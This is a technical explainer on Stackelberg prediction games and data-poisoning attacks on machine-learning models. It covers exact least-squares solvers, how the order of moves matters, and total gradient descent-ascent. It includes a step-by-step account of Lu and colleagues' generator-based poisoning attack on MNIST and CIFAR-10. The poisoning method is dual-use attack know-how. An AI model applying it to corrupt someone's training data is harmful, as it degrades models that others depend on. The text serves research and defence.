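The solvers for the spam game can stop at a local optimum, which may be much worse than the best solution. *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data* (Bishop, Gerding and Tran-Thanh, 2020) presents a version of the game that can be solved exactly. In this version, the learner predicts a number instead of a class, using a linear model and squared error. Each example has a true value yᵢ and a value zᵢ that the data generator would like the learner to predict. A health insurance applicant, for instance, might want the insurer to predict lower medical costs.

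The learner trains on a sample that it has verified, perhaps at some expense, and the manipulation comes later, when people submit new data. Some later papers on this game loosely describe the training data as manipulated, but in their equations, too, the data generator sees w before it moves.

For each example, the data generator minimises

(w·x′ − z)² + γ‖x′ − x‖²

where γ sets the price of changing the data. The best response again lies along the weight vector, at x′ = x + τw, and this time there is a formula for τ:

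τ = (z − w·x)/(γ + ‖w‖²)

Write α for ‖w‖²/γ. After the manipulation, the learner's prediction is

(w·x + αz)/(1 + α)

which is a weighted average of the honest prediction and the one the data generator wants. Suppose the honest prediction is 10, the data generator wants 6, ‖w‖² = 1 and γ = 3. Then α = 1/3 and the prediction is 9. If ‖w‖² were 3, it would be 8. As in the spam game, larger weights give the data generator more influence.

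The learner must choose w to bring these averages as close as possible to the true values. Its total squared error is a fraction whose numerator and denominator both depend on w, and it isn't convex. Bishop and colleagues find the smallest possible error by bisection. They guess its value, q, then minimise the numerator minus q times the denominator. This minimum is positive if q is too low, negative if q is too high, and zero if q is right, so each test halves the range in which the answer can lie. Each test is a non-convex problem, but the S-lemma, a theorem about pairs of quadratic functions, turns it into an equivalent semidefinite program, a convex problem about matrices without negative eigenvalues, for which reliable solvers exist.

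They tested the method on the medical bills of 1,338 people, with simulated customers who wanted the insurer's prediction to be $100 or $300 too low. They compared it with ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Against the $100 customers, the exact solution was at least $45 more accurate on average when γ was above 0.4. Against the $300 customers, its advantage was at least $120 when γ was above 0.5.

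The learner's training sample in these tests included what every customer wanted. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that this information will often be unavailable, and the NeurIPS meta-review (2020) described the setting as fairly narrow.

### From two hours to less than a second

Bisection is slow because it solves about 30 semidefinite programs in a row. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* that solving one is enough. They treat q as another unknown in the program instead of guessing it. They then change coordinates so that most of the program's large matrix becomes diagonal. The result is a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that is much faster to solve.

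With 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, bisection took 7,496 seconds, the single semidefinite program 178 seconds, and the cone program 0.37 seconds. The paper therefore claims that the cone program is more than 20,000 times faster than bisection. Including the additional 0.4 seconds needed for the change of coordinates reduces the speed-up to a little under 10,000 times.

That preparatory step becomes the bottleneck when there are many features. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) removed it in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* by substituting new variables:

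u = 2w/(√γ(1 + α)) and v = (α − 1)/(α + 1)

Since ‖w‖² = γα, these always satisfy ‖u‖² + v² = 1, so (u, v) is a point on a sphere of radius 1. In the example with ‖w‖² = 1 and γ = 3, v = −0.5 and ‖u‖² = 0.75. The prediction after manipulation becomes

(√γ/2) u·x + ((1 + v)/2) z

The prediction no longer contains a fraction and is linear in u and v. The learner's whole problem, including the opponent's response, is now an ordinary least-squares fit restricted to a sphere. The sphere is not convex, but optimisation researchers have studied this problem for decades and have fast methods that find the global minimum. Their running time is roughly proportional to the number of non-zero entries in the data. With 15,000 examples, 30,000 features and 0.1% of the entries non-zero, the cone program took 1,082 seconds and the best sphere method took 0.24 seconds.

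*Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, April 2026) presents the newest solver, which alternates between two simple steps. One solves a system of linear equations whose matrix never changes, so the slowest part of the work is done only once. The other moves the solution back onto the sphere. On sparse data with 15,000 examples and 30,000 features, the new solver took 0.68 seconds and the 2022 method took 1.35 seconds on the same computer. With 90,000 examples, the 2022 method was faster, taking 2.8 seconds compared with 9.0 for the new solver.

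Wei and colleagues' argument that their method always reaches the global optimum has a gap. They show that it converges to a stationary point, where no small move along the sphere changes the error to first order, and infer that this point must be the best one. But the worst point on the sphere is also stationary. The optimality conditions Wang and colleagues gave in 2022 exclude such points with an extra requirement on curvature. The new method did find the right answer on the real datasets, where its error differed from the cone program's by less than 0.01%.

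*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey, treats the game in which the learner commits first as a special case of performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the data they are meant to predict. The exact solvers still work only for linear models with squared error, and Wei and colleagues leave highly nonlinear models to future work.

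## What moving first or second is worth

Stackelberg's first firm gained by committing to its output because neither firm wanted to flood the market. In a zero-sum game, the players have no such common interest, and a player who commits to a definite move cannot gain by it and may lose.

Suppose the attacker chooses x to make a loss L(x, w) large, and the learner chooses w to make the same loss small. The resulting loss is max_x min_w L(x, w) if the attacker moves first and min_w max_x L(x, w) if the learner does.

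max_x min_w L(x, w) ≤ min_w max_x L(x, w)

This holds because, for any x and w, the lowest loss the learner can reach against x is at most L(x, w), and the highest loss the attacker can cause against w is at least L(x, w). The loss the attacker can guarantee by committing to x therefore never exceeds the highest loss the learner can face after committing to w, even when each makes its best commitment. So moving second never hurts either player. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) add in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the losses under the two best commitments are equal only if the game has a Nash equilibrium in which neither player randomises.

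### A tight filter or a loose one

Suppose a learner filters out suspicious examples before training and can set the filter tight or loose. The attacker can place its poison near the honest data or far from it, where the poison does more damage but is easier to spot. The invented figures below show how many percentage points of accuracy the learner loses.

| | Far poison | Near poison |
|---|---|---|
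| Tight filter | 1 | 2 |
| Loose filter | 5 | 1 |

The tight filter does worse than the loose one against near poison because it misses most of the poison and throws away honest examples.

If the attacker moves first, the learner answers far poison with the tight filter and near poison with the loose one, and loses 1 point either way. If the learner moves first, the attacker answers the tight filter with near poison, for a loss of 2 points, and the loose filter with far poison, for a loss of 5. The learner therefore chooses the tight filter and loses 2 points, one more than if it moves second.

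No pair of definite moves is stable here. If the attacker used near poison, the learner would switch to the loose filter. The attacker would then switch to far poison, the learner would tighten the filter, and the attacker would go back to near poison.

The players can stop this cycle by randomising. If the learner uses the tight filter with probability p, it expects to lose 5 − 4p against far poison and 1 + p against near poison. These are equal at p = 0.8, where the expected loss is 1.8 whatever the attacker does. An attacker that chooses far poison with probability 0.2 causes an expected loss of 1.8 against either filter. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so this pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

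### Announcing the odds

Now suppose the learner announces that it will use the tight filter 80% of the time, but keeps each draw secret. The attacker still expects 1.8 from either kind of poison, so the announcement does not hurt the learner. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where it would be foolish to announce that you will play rock, but safe to announce that you will play each move a third of the time. In a zero-sum game, the best odds to commit to are also the equilibrium odds, and announcing them neither helps nor hurts.

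The order matters again if the attacker sees which filter the learner has drawn before choosing its poison. It would then choose the most damaging poison for each filter, and the learner would lose an average of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6 points with the 80:20 mixture. The learner would do better to use the tight filter every time and lose 2 points.

*2 × 2 Zero-Sum Games with Commitments and Noisy Observations* (Sun, Perlaza and Jean-Marie, 2022) analyzes the intermediate case, in which the follower knows the leader's probabilities and gets a noisy observation of the action drawn. The leader's payoff always lies between its payoffs when the follower sees nothing of the draw and when the follower sees it perfectly. In the filter game, if the attacker identifies the setting correctly 75% of the time, the learner's best plan is to use the tight filter about 92% of the time, for a loss of 1.92.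 Even this fairly inaccurate leak removes more than half the value of secrecy. At 90% accuracy the loss is 1.97.

Sun and colleagues also show that seeing the result of the random draw matters only if the game's only equilibrium is randomised. If near poison caused a loss of 3 points under the loose filter instead of 1, the tight filter would be better against both kinds of poison. The attacker would then always choose near poison, and the loss would be 2 points regardless of the order of moves. The order also makes no difference in the zero-sum reduction when the loss is convex, which is why Steinhardt and colleagues could swap the maximum and the minimum.

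Learners don't usually announce their odds, so an attacker might have to infer them from the learner's past actions. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) examines followers who have a limited number of observations of the leader. In its zero-sum example, the leader does better than it would if the follower knew the odds exactly, but this advantage shrinks exponentially as the number of observations grows.

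In games that are not zero-sum, a leader can gain even more by committing to probabilities for its moves than by committing to a single move. In Conitzer's example, the leader chooses up or down and the follower chooses left or right.

| Leader's payoff, follower's payoff | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the players move at the same time, up is always better for the first player, so the second chooses left and both get 1. If the first player commits to down, the second chooses right and the first gets 2. The first player does better still by committing to play down just over half the time, because the second still prefers right and the first then averages almost 2.5. Conitzer explains that committing to the best mixed strategy never leaves a leader worse off than a Nash equilibrium would, provided that the follower breaks ties in the leader's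 favour. The poisoning game that Lu and colleagues study is not zero-sum, so the attacker may gain from moving first.

### The order experiment on handwritten digits

Lu and colleagues tested both orders on MNIST, with a poison budget of 3% and the same three models as in their other comparisons.

| Drop in accuracy (points) | Logistic regression | Small network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
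| Attacker leads | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 |
| Learner leads | 2.56 | 1.06 | 0.47 |

The attack was weaker on every model when the learner led, and it lost more than half its effect on the convolutional network. The gaps are probably not noise, since the attacker-led figures had a standard deviation of at most 0.07 points over three runs. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model is more robust if the learner acts before the attacker, even without a defence.

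This is compatible with the inequality, which says that the learner should prefer to move second when one player raises a loss and the other lowers the same loss. Moving second helps in that case because the learner can use what it has seen to reduce that loss. Lu and colleagues' learner uses what it has seen to reduce its training loss, but the experiment measures accuracy on clean data.

The one-parameter model from earlier shows how reducing training error can increase error on honest examples. The learner has 100 honest examples that average 20 and ten poisoned examples at 75. Leaving aside the spread of the honest examples, its total squared error is 30,250 at w = 20 and 27,500 at w = 25, so it moves to 25. This reduces the total error on the training set by 2,750 but increases the error on the honest examples by 2,500. A learner that minimized clean error and knew which examples were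 honest would have stayed at 20.

Also, the learner may not have moved first in the second row of the table. In Lu and colleagues' main comparison, the learner trained a new model after the attacker had finished its poison, and they describe no other procedure for the reversed order. If they did the same in both rows, the learner chose its final parameters after seeing the poison each time, and the experiment changed only how the attacker computed the poison.

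On that reading, the attacker in the first row took account of how a simulated learner would respond to each change in the poison, while in the second row the simulated learner anticipated the attacker's response. The differences of 0.23, 0.44 and 0.64 points then measure how much the attacker gains by planning for the learner's response, but they provide little evidence about whether a real learner should try to act first.

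The reversed game is trivial if the learner moves first by fixing its parameters w. Poison that arrives later cannot hurt it, because the attacker's objective L(D_v, w) depends on the poison only through w. The learner in the spam game could lead by publishing its parameters because the attacker then manipulated the mail to be filtered. A poisoning attacker manipulates the training data, so a learner that still needs that data has to commit to something it chooses before the parameters, such as a training procedure or a filter.

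### Does a disclosed attack leave an easy problem?

Brückner and Scheffer thought it unnatural for the attacker to lead, because a learner that knows how the data will change "only has to solve a simple optimization problem", namely to fit a model to the changed data.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, make a similar point about attacks on finished models. Any attack that doesn't depend on the learner's model produces inputs from some fixed distribution. If the attacker has to move first, the learner can collect samples from that distribution and train on them, or train a detector to recognise them. Several published detectors worked when the attacker moved first but failed when Carlini and Wagner designed attacks against them. Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules about who moves first might have prevented these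 failures.

The objection is a good one for the problem Brückner and Scheffer had in mind, where the model has to perform on the changed data. A poisoned learner has to perform on clean data but trains on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. Finding the best fit to that mixture may well be easy, but the attacker planned for the learner to do that.

To do better, the learner would have to know which examples are poisoned. Suppose it receives 110 numbers that average 25, ten of which are 75. An attacker may have added those ten to 100 honest numbers that average 20, or all 110 may be honest. The data are identical in both cases, but the best w is 20 in the first and 25 in the second. If the learner guesses wrong, it adds 25 to its average squared error on honest data. It can hedge by choosing 22.5, which adds 6.25 in either case.

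*A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) assumes a learner in this position, which has no examples it knows to be clean and doesn't know whether an attack has taken place or which classes the attacker chose. The attacker often knows far more. Koh and colleagues assume a perfect-knowledge attacker that even has the test data, though they concede that a real one might know less.

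Steinhardt and colleagues describe a game in which the attacker adds its poison and the learner then trains, but they also assume that the attacker knows the learner's algorithm in full. The learner therefore moves twice in effect, committing to an algorithm before the attack and computing the parameters afterwards. In the filter game, if the attacker knows the learner's filter setting, the learner loses 2 points even though it trains last. It can reduce this loss to 1.8 by drawing the setting at random and keeping the draw secret, and researchers have studied randomised filters for this purpose.

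The learner can get its loss down to 1 only if it can choose its filter after the poison arrives and recognise which kind of poison it is. Sun and colleagues' analysis also covers this case, with the players' roles exchanged. If the learner knows the attacker's odds and can tell far poison from near poison 75% of the time, it loses 1.57 points. At 90%, it loses 1.31. The benefit of moving second therefore depends on how well the learner can tell the two kinds apart, and if it can't do so at all, its loss is back at 1.8.

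### The slower player leads

The games described so far fix the order of moves in advance. Zrnic and colleagues argue that in repeated play, the order depends on how quickly each side adapts. They study strategic classification, in which people, called agents, change their data to get a better result from a model, for example by opening extra credit cards to improve a credit score. Researchers usually assume that the learner leads by publishing a model and the agents follow.

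A provider that keeps the same spam filter for months is the leader, as in Brückner and Scheffer's game. But if the provider retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their messages once a week, later filters will screen most copies of a message designed for today's filter. The spammers then do best to send messages that will still work after the filter has adapted to them, which is the leader's problem. The player that changes more slowly is therefore the leader, and a learner can become the follower by retraining more often than the attacker changes its attack.

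Zrnic and colleagues prove that play approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the slower player leads, if the difference in speed is large enough and both sides learn sensibly. When the learner leads, the proof also requires its loss to be convex after accounting for the agents' response. As a real example of agents who lead, they cite groups of ride-sharing drivers who have logged off together to create an artificial shortage, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and then logged back on.

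More surprisingly, both sides can prefer the agents to lead. In a one-feature version of their linear regression example, the honest feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome equals the feature plus some noise. The learner predicts θ times the feature. The agents want high predictions, and each adds the same amount m, up to 2, to the feature. Apart from the noise, the learner's expected loss is

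½[(1 − θ)² + m²θ²]

and the agents gain mθ.

If the learner leads, the agents take θ as given and shift by the full 2. The learner anticipates this and chooses θ = 0.2, so its loss and the agents' gain are both 0.4. If the agents lead, they know that the learner will respond to a shift of m with θ = 1/(1 + m²), so a large shift would make the learner almost ignore the feature. Their gain, m/(1 + m²), is highest at m = 1. The learner then chooses θ = 0.5, its loss falls to 0.25, and the agents' gain rises to 0.5.

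The agents hold back when they lead because the learner's distrust would hurt them. If they could shift by at most 1, the order of play would not affect the result. The example also relies on a model without a constant term, since a learner with one could subtract a shift it had already seen. For logistic regression, Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side does worse when the agents lead. In their simulations, both sides often did strictly better, but the difference disappeared when the agents had little room to manipulate or when 90% of them already had a positive label.

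The argument about speed also applies to poisoning, at least when a learner regularly retrains on data that an attacker can influence, but the shared preference probably doesn't carry over. Zrnic and colleagues' agents want favorable predictions for themselves, and the learner tries to predict well on the data they have changed. A poisoning attacker wants the model to fail on clean data, so it has no reason to limit its changes to help the learner.

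### Misleading a follower that learns

A follower that must learn the leader's commitment from experience may be easier to exploit than one that knows it. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş, 2026) studies a follower that uses the upper confidence bound method. The follower averages the rewards from each option, adds a bonus for options it has seldom tried, and picks the option with the highest total.

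In their worked example, the follower chooses between options A and B, and the leader can be generous or selfish. When the leader is generous, A gives the follower 1, B gives the follower nothing, and the leader gets nothing. When the leader is selfish, A gives the follower 0.45 and B gives 0.55, and the leader gets 1 if the follower picks A. The leader's best fixed strategy is to be generous at random one time in eleven, which makes A and B equally good for the follower. The leader then gets 10/11, or about 0.91, per round on average, as long as the follower breaks the tie by picking A.

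A deceptive leader plays generously for about the first 1,000 rounds and then selfishly. By then the follower's average payoff from A is so high that it keeps picking A for about 3,500 more rounds, even though B would now give it a higher payoff. The leader gets a payoff of 1 in each of those rounds. Kocabay and colleagues prove that deception beats the Stackelberg value whenever the leader's extra payoff in the second phase exceeds what it gave up in the first.

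Their example doesn't meet that condition. The leader gains an extra 0.09 per round from the trap for 3,526 rounds, or about 320 in total, but loses about 910 in the generous phase. They still report a large gain. Over 200,000 rounds, a leader that deceived the follower and then returned to the fixed odds earned 150,188, compared with 95,009 for one that used the fixed odds throughout. The gain seems to come from how the follower chooses between A and B when they are equally good, as they are with the fixed odds. An undeceived follower then picks A only about half the time, while one whose past rewards from A were high picks it more often. If the follower had always settled the tie in the leader's favour, the fixed odds would have earned about 181,800, more than either leader got.

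Deception also did badly in randomly generated games, earning 2,107 compared with 9,897 for the fixed odds. A follower that checked for sudden drops in reward escaped the trap after three rounds, and the leader ended up slightly worse off than if it had been honest.

The same problem can arise with the roles reversed, when the leader learns from data the follower supplies. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) analyses a leader that estimates a follower's private costs from the follower's past behaviour. The follower knows how the leader learns and can distort that behaviour. Such manipulation need not hurt the leader, and in one example it helps by partly cancelling a bias in the leader's own estimates.

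## Total gradient descent-ascent, step by step

Stackelberg's leading firm had a formula for its rival's response, but an attacker has no such formula for a neural network's response, so it has to search for effective poison. The usual way to search over thousands of pixels at once is gradient ascent, which moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the objective. In the game that Lu and colleagues set up, gradient ascent never changes the poison. The attacker's objective L(D_v, w) depends on the poison only through the learner's parameters w, so its partial derivative with respect to the poison, ∇_x ℓ, is zero.

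Total gradient descent-ascent (TGDA) adds the poison's indirect effect, through the learner's parameters w, to the attacker's gradient. Evtushenko published the method in 1974 for minimax problems, and Lu and colleagues built their poisoning attack on it.

### The attacker's gradient

Write x for the poison and suppose that the learner has trained all the way to a minimum of its loss f. The gradient of f with respect to the parameters is then zero:

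∇_w f(x, w*(x)) = 0

If the attacker changes x slightly, the learner moves to a new minimum, where the gradient is again zero. The change in x and the resulting change in w* must therefore have cancelling effects on the gradient:

∇_wx f + ∇_ww f · (dw*/dx) = 0

Here ∇_wx f measures how much a change in the poison shifts the training gradient. The matrix ∇_ww f, called the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the training loss and measures its curvature. If the Hessian has an inverse, the learner's response is

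dw*/dx = −(∇_ww f)⁻¹ ∇_wx f

The chain rule then gives the rate at which the attacker's objective changes with the poison, counting the learner's response. This is the total derivative:

D_x ℓ = ∇_x ℓ − ∇_wx f (∇_ww f)⁻¹ ∇_w ℓ

(One of these formulas needs the transpose of ∇_wx f for the dimensions to match.) In poisoning, the first term is zero, and the second is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient ∇_w ℓ gives the parameter changes that would do the most harm on clean data. The inverse Hessian gives more weight to changes in directions where the training loss is flat, because the learner's parameters move more easily there. Finally, ∇_wx f converts the result into changes to the poison.

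Poisoning researchers had used this derivative before. According to Lu and colleagues, Biggio and colleagues solved for dw*/dx exactly for support vector machines in 2012, and Muñoz-González and colleagues approximated it for neural networks in 2017. Those attacks produced one poisoned example at a time.

### An example with one parameter

Suppose there are nine honest examples at 0 and one poisoned example at x. The learner fits a single number w by squared error, halved to keep the derivatives tidy, and the attacker wants w to be far from 0:

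f = 9w²/2 + (x − w)²/2 and ℓ = w²/2

The gradient of f with respect to w is 10w − x, so the best response is w = x/10, the mean of the ten examples. The Hessian is 10, ∇_wx f is −1, and ∇_w ℓ is w. The total derivative is

D_x ℓ = 0 − (−1)(1/10)w = w/10

At the best response this equals x/100. We can check the answer directly: substituting w = x/10 into ℓ gives x²/200, whose derivative is x/100.

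TGDA alternates between the players. The attacker takes a step up its total derivative, x ← x + αD_x ℓ, and the learner takes an ordinary training step, w ← w − β∇_w f. Suppose the step sizes are α = 10 and β = 0.05, and the game starts at x = 1 with the learner at its best response.

| | Poison x | Learner's w | Best response to x | Clean loss ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0050 |
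| After one round | 1.1 | 0.105 | 0.11 | 0.0055 |
| After two rounds | 1.205 | 0.1128 | 0.1205 | 0.0064 |

In the first round, the total derivative is 0.1/10 = 0.01, so x rises by 0.1. The learner's gradient is now 10 × 0.1 − 1.1 = −0.1, and its step raises w to 0.105, halfway to the new best response. The attacker next moves x by 0.105 instead of 0.11, because the formula uses the current w, which lags behind the best response.

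If the players continued this way, x would grow without limit, so the attacker again has to stop at the edge of the range the learner accepts.

The starting point matters too. At x = 0 and w = 0 the total derivative is zero, so the attacker never moves, even though x = 0 is its worst possible choice. This happens because the model is at the minimum of the clean loss, where very small changes to the model barely increase that loss. An attacker that starts from copies of clean data and a well-trained model is in a similar position, but it can still make progress because a model that fits one set of images perfectly will not be at the exact minimum for another set.

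### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

In the example, inverting the Hessian meant dividing by 10. A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which would take up about four terabytes, and inverting it would be harder still. But the attacker needs only the product of the inverse and one vector, ∇_w ℓ. This product is the vector v that solves

∇_ww f · v = ∇_w ℓ

The conjugate gradient method solves such equations without storing the matrix. It starts with a guess for v, measures the error, and moves v by the best distance in a direction based on that error. It repeats these steps, choosing each new direction so that moving along it doesn't undo earlier progress.

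Each step requires the product of the Hessian and a vector u. Software can compute this by multiplying the training gradient ∇_w f by u to get a single number, then differentiating that number with respect to w. This takes a small multiple of the compute needed for an ordinary gradient. Once the attacker has v, it gets the total derivative in the same way, by differentiating −v·∇_w f with respect to the poison while keeping v fixed.

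If the Hessian is positive definite, so that the loss curves upwards in every direction, conjugate gradient needs at most as many steps as there are parameters. In practice people stop much sooner, which affects some directions more than others. Suppose there are two parameters, with curvatures 10 and 1, and ∇_w ℓ = (1, 1). The correct answer is v = (0.1, 1). Starting from zero, one step gives about (0.18, 0.18), and two steps give the exact answer. Stopping after one step would leave v at less than a fifth of its correct value in the flat direction, where the learner's parameters shift most easily.

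According to *Newton-type Methods for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020), the memory TGDA needs grows in proportion to the number of variables, as with ordinary gradient steps. The time for one round grows with the number of attacker variables plus the number of learner parameters times the number of conjugate gradient steps. Lu and colleagues report that a round with 20 attacker steps and one learner step takes ten times as much computation as a round with one attacker step and 20 learner steps. This implies that one attacker step takes about as much computation as 20 learner steps.

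### Other ways to follow the learner

Other solvers differ mainly in how well they track the learner's best response. When x moved from 1 to 1.1 in the example, the best response moved from 0.1 to 0.11, but the learner's gradient step reached only 0.105. Wang, Zhang and Ba (2019), in *On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally*, propose follow-the-ridge, which also shifts the simulated learner by the response that the formula predicts. That shift is 0.1 × 1/10 = 0.01 here, so w goes straight to 0.11. Zhang and colleagues propose gradient-descent-Newton, which divides the learner's gradient by the curvature and also reaches 0.11 in one step. In unrolling, the attacker avoids the inverse Hessian by simulating k training steps and differentiating through all of them. With β = 0.05, this gives a response rate of 0.05 after one step and 0.075 after two, and the rate approaches the correct value of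 0.1 as k grows. TGDA can therefore be regarded as the limit of unrolling.

For zero-sum games, Zhang and colleagues find that TGDA, follow-the-ridge and gradient-descent-Newton cost about the same per round. Gradient-descent-Newton converges faster near a solution if the learner's loss is much more curved in some directions than in others. Lu and colleagues nevertheless chose TGDA because it seemed the most effective in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. Their formula for follow-the-ridge also appears to have a sign error. The printed correction suits a leader that minimises its objective, whereas their attacker maximises. In the example, it would move w down to 0.09 instead of up to 0.11. If their code had the same error, the preliminary experiments were unfair to follow-the-ridge.

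These solvers are still used outside data poisoning. *Generative modeling using evolved quantum Boltzmann machines* (2025) describes follow-the-ridge as a way to train a quantum generative model. *Attacking and Securing Community Detection* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the total derivative for an attacker who adds and removes links in a network so that an algorithm won't group certain people together. A defender then edits the network to undo the damage. On a network of 5,304 co-authors, the score for how widely the targets were spread across communities was 3.61% before the attack, 6.06% after it, and 3.58% after the defence. When the attacker planned for the defender's response, the score after the defence was 4.54%, although the attacker may have changed more links to achieve this.

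The last factor in Niu and colleagues' printed total derivative should be the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the defender's edits, but they give the gradient with respect to the attacker's own edits. In a poisoning game, this error would make the whole derivative zero, because the gradient with respect to the attacker's own moves is zero.

### A generator for the poison

Lu and colleagues train a second neural network, the generator, which takes a clean image and its label and produces a poisoned image with the same label. The attacker now adjusts the generator's parameters θ instead of adjusting the poisoned images directly. The total derivative has the same form as before, with θ in place of x.

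For MNIST, they split the 60,000 training images into 42,000 for training and 18,000 for validation. With a budget of ε = 3%, the generator has to turn 1,260 of the training images into poison. The procedure is as follows:

1. The attacker trains the generator to reproduce clean images, and trains a simulated learner on the clean data until it converges.
2. In each round of the attack, the generator takes m steps up its total derivative, and the simulated learner then takes n ordinary training steps on the clean and poisoned data together. The default is m = 1 and n = 20, and the attack makes 200 passes through the data.
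3. The generator produces the final poison, and Lu and colleagues test it on a new model, which they train from scratch with the same settings as the original clean model.

The generator has the same number of parameters whether it produces a hundred poisoned images or ten thousand, so the attacker's optimisation problem doesn't grow with ε. Lu and colleagues report that the running time doesn't grow either, whereas an attack that optimises images one by one takes longer with each added image. But a generator can only produce poison that a single function of the image and label can express, and Lu and colleagues suspect that their generator was not expressive enough for the strongest attacks on neural networks.

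They describe the attack as at least an order of magnitude faster than earlier ones, but that depends on the comparison. The running times on MNIST, in hours, were:

| Attack | Logistic regression | Small network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGDA | 1.1 | 15 | 75 |
| Unrolling, one image at a time | 27 | 239 | 2,153 |
| Zero-sum with a target model | 19 | 73 | 246 |
| Zero-sum | 0.7 | 13 | 63 |

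TGDA was 16 to 29 times faster than unrolling. Compared with the zero-sum attack with a target model, TGDA was 17 times faster on logistic regression but only three to five times faster on the networks. The plain zero-sum attack was slightly faster than TGDA but did not harm the networks.

Attacking larger models still takes a lot of computation. To poison ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Lu and colleagues divided the data into eight parts and ran TGDA on each part on a separate GPU, which took 162 hours. Each GPU presumably computed poison for a learner that saw only that GPU's part of the data, which is a further departure from the game as stated.

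### How many steps each player should take

Lu and colleagues varied m and n on two of the MNIST models. The table gives the accuracy of the newly trained model, in per cent.

| Attacker steps m | Learner steps n | Logistic regression | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | | 92.35 | 98.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 92.30 | 98.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 89.97 | 97.03 |
| 1 | 20 | 89.56 | 96.54 |
| 20 | 1 | 89.29 | 96.33 |
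| 20 | 20 | 89.77 | 96.85 |

The attack hardly works if the simulated learner never trains, but one learner step per round produces most of the damage. Lu and colleagues had argued for a large number of learner steps, n, because real learners train until they converge. Raising n from 1 to 20 did make the attack more damaging when the attacker took one step per round (m = 1). But the most damaging attack used 20 attacker steps for each learner step, which took ten times as much computation as the default.

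It's hard to draw a general rule from these figures. The attacker made 20 times as many updates with m = 20 as with m = 1, so its advantage may come from the extra updates rather than the ratio of m to n. But extra updates don't explain everything, since m = n = 20 did less damage than either setting where only one player took 20 steps. The differences between settings are larger than the variation between runs at the default setting.

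Lu and colleagues also tested the attack without first training the generator to reproduce clean images. The accuracy lost to the attack fell from 2.79 to 0.26 points on logistic regression, from 1.50 to 0.57 on the small network, and from 1.11 to 0.41 on the convolutional network. The poisoned images no longer looked like digits. They conclude that poison needs to look like the clean data, but the learner in this test had no filter to remove strange images. A network may be able to fit strange images separately, without changing how it treats ordinary digits. Alternatively, a generator that starts from random parameters may need more updates than it was given here.

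### What the theory guarantees

*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) analyses this kind of procedure in general games and defines a local version of the Stackelberg equilibrium. At such a point, the follower's loss has zero gradient and curves upwards in every direction, so the follower can't improve by a small move. The leader's total derivative is also zero, and the leader can't gain from a small move either, even after the follower responds.

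Their main condition is that the follower learns faster than the leader. Both players' steps shrink over time, but the leader's shrink faster, so the ratio of the leader's step to the follower's tends to zero. In one of their simulations, the leader's step in round k is 1/k and the follower's is 1/k^(2/3), so by round 1,000 the steps are 0.001 and 0.01. Because the follower adapts so much faster, the leader can treat it as if it had already responded, which is what the total derivative assumes.

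That simulation is a version of the game between two firms, with a price of 100 minus total output and unit costs of 5 for the leader and 2 for the follower. When each firm followed its ordinary gradient, they settled at the Nash equilibrium, with outputs of about 30.7 and 33.7. When the leader followed its total derivative instead, they settled at the Stackelberg equilibrium, with outputs of 46 and 26. This raised the leader's profit from 940 to 1,058.

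The guarantee for larger problems is local. The players will converge to a local Stackelberg equilibrium if they start close enough to it and the follower's Hessian is invertible nearby. The theorem doesn't show how to find a suitable starting point, and it doesn't rule out better equilibria elsewhere. Fiez and colleagues also warn that outside zero-sum games, the players may settle at a point that is not a Stackelberg equilibrium, or cycle without settling. The poisoning game is not zero-sum, so an attacker whose attack has stopped improving has not necessarily found an equilibrium.

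Lu and colleagues' attack doesn't meet the condition on speed. Their step sizes are fixed at 0.01 for the attacker and 0.1 for the learner, so the ratio doesn't tend to zero, and their most damaging setting gave the attacker 20 steps for each of the learner's. The theory also assumes that the total derivative is zero at the equilibrium. In the one-parameter example, the attacker's best choice is at the edge of the permitted range, where the total derivative is still positive.

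### Where neural networks break the assumptions

The formula for the learner's response requires that training has finished and that the Hessian is invertible, and often neither is true for a neural network. In the simulation, the learner has taken only a few steps since the poison last changed. The estimated response rate would still be correct if the loss were quadratic, as in the one-parameter example. In a network, the curvature of the loss changes as the parameters move, so the formula may give the wrong rate until training has finished.

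A partly trained network may also be at a point where the loss curves downwards in some directions. Along those directions, the formula predicts that the learner will move the opposite way from how gradient descent would move it. The conjugate gradient method can also fail there, because it relies on positive curvature.

A common remedy is damping, which adds a positive number δ to the curvature in every direction before solving for v. With enough damping, all the curvatures become positive, but the attacker underestimates how far the learner will move. If the true curvature is 10, damping of 10 halves the estimated response. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) shows that unrolling only a few training steps has a similar effect. Both methods largely ignore directions where the training loss is nearly flat.

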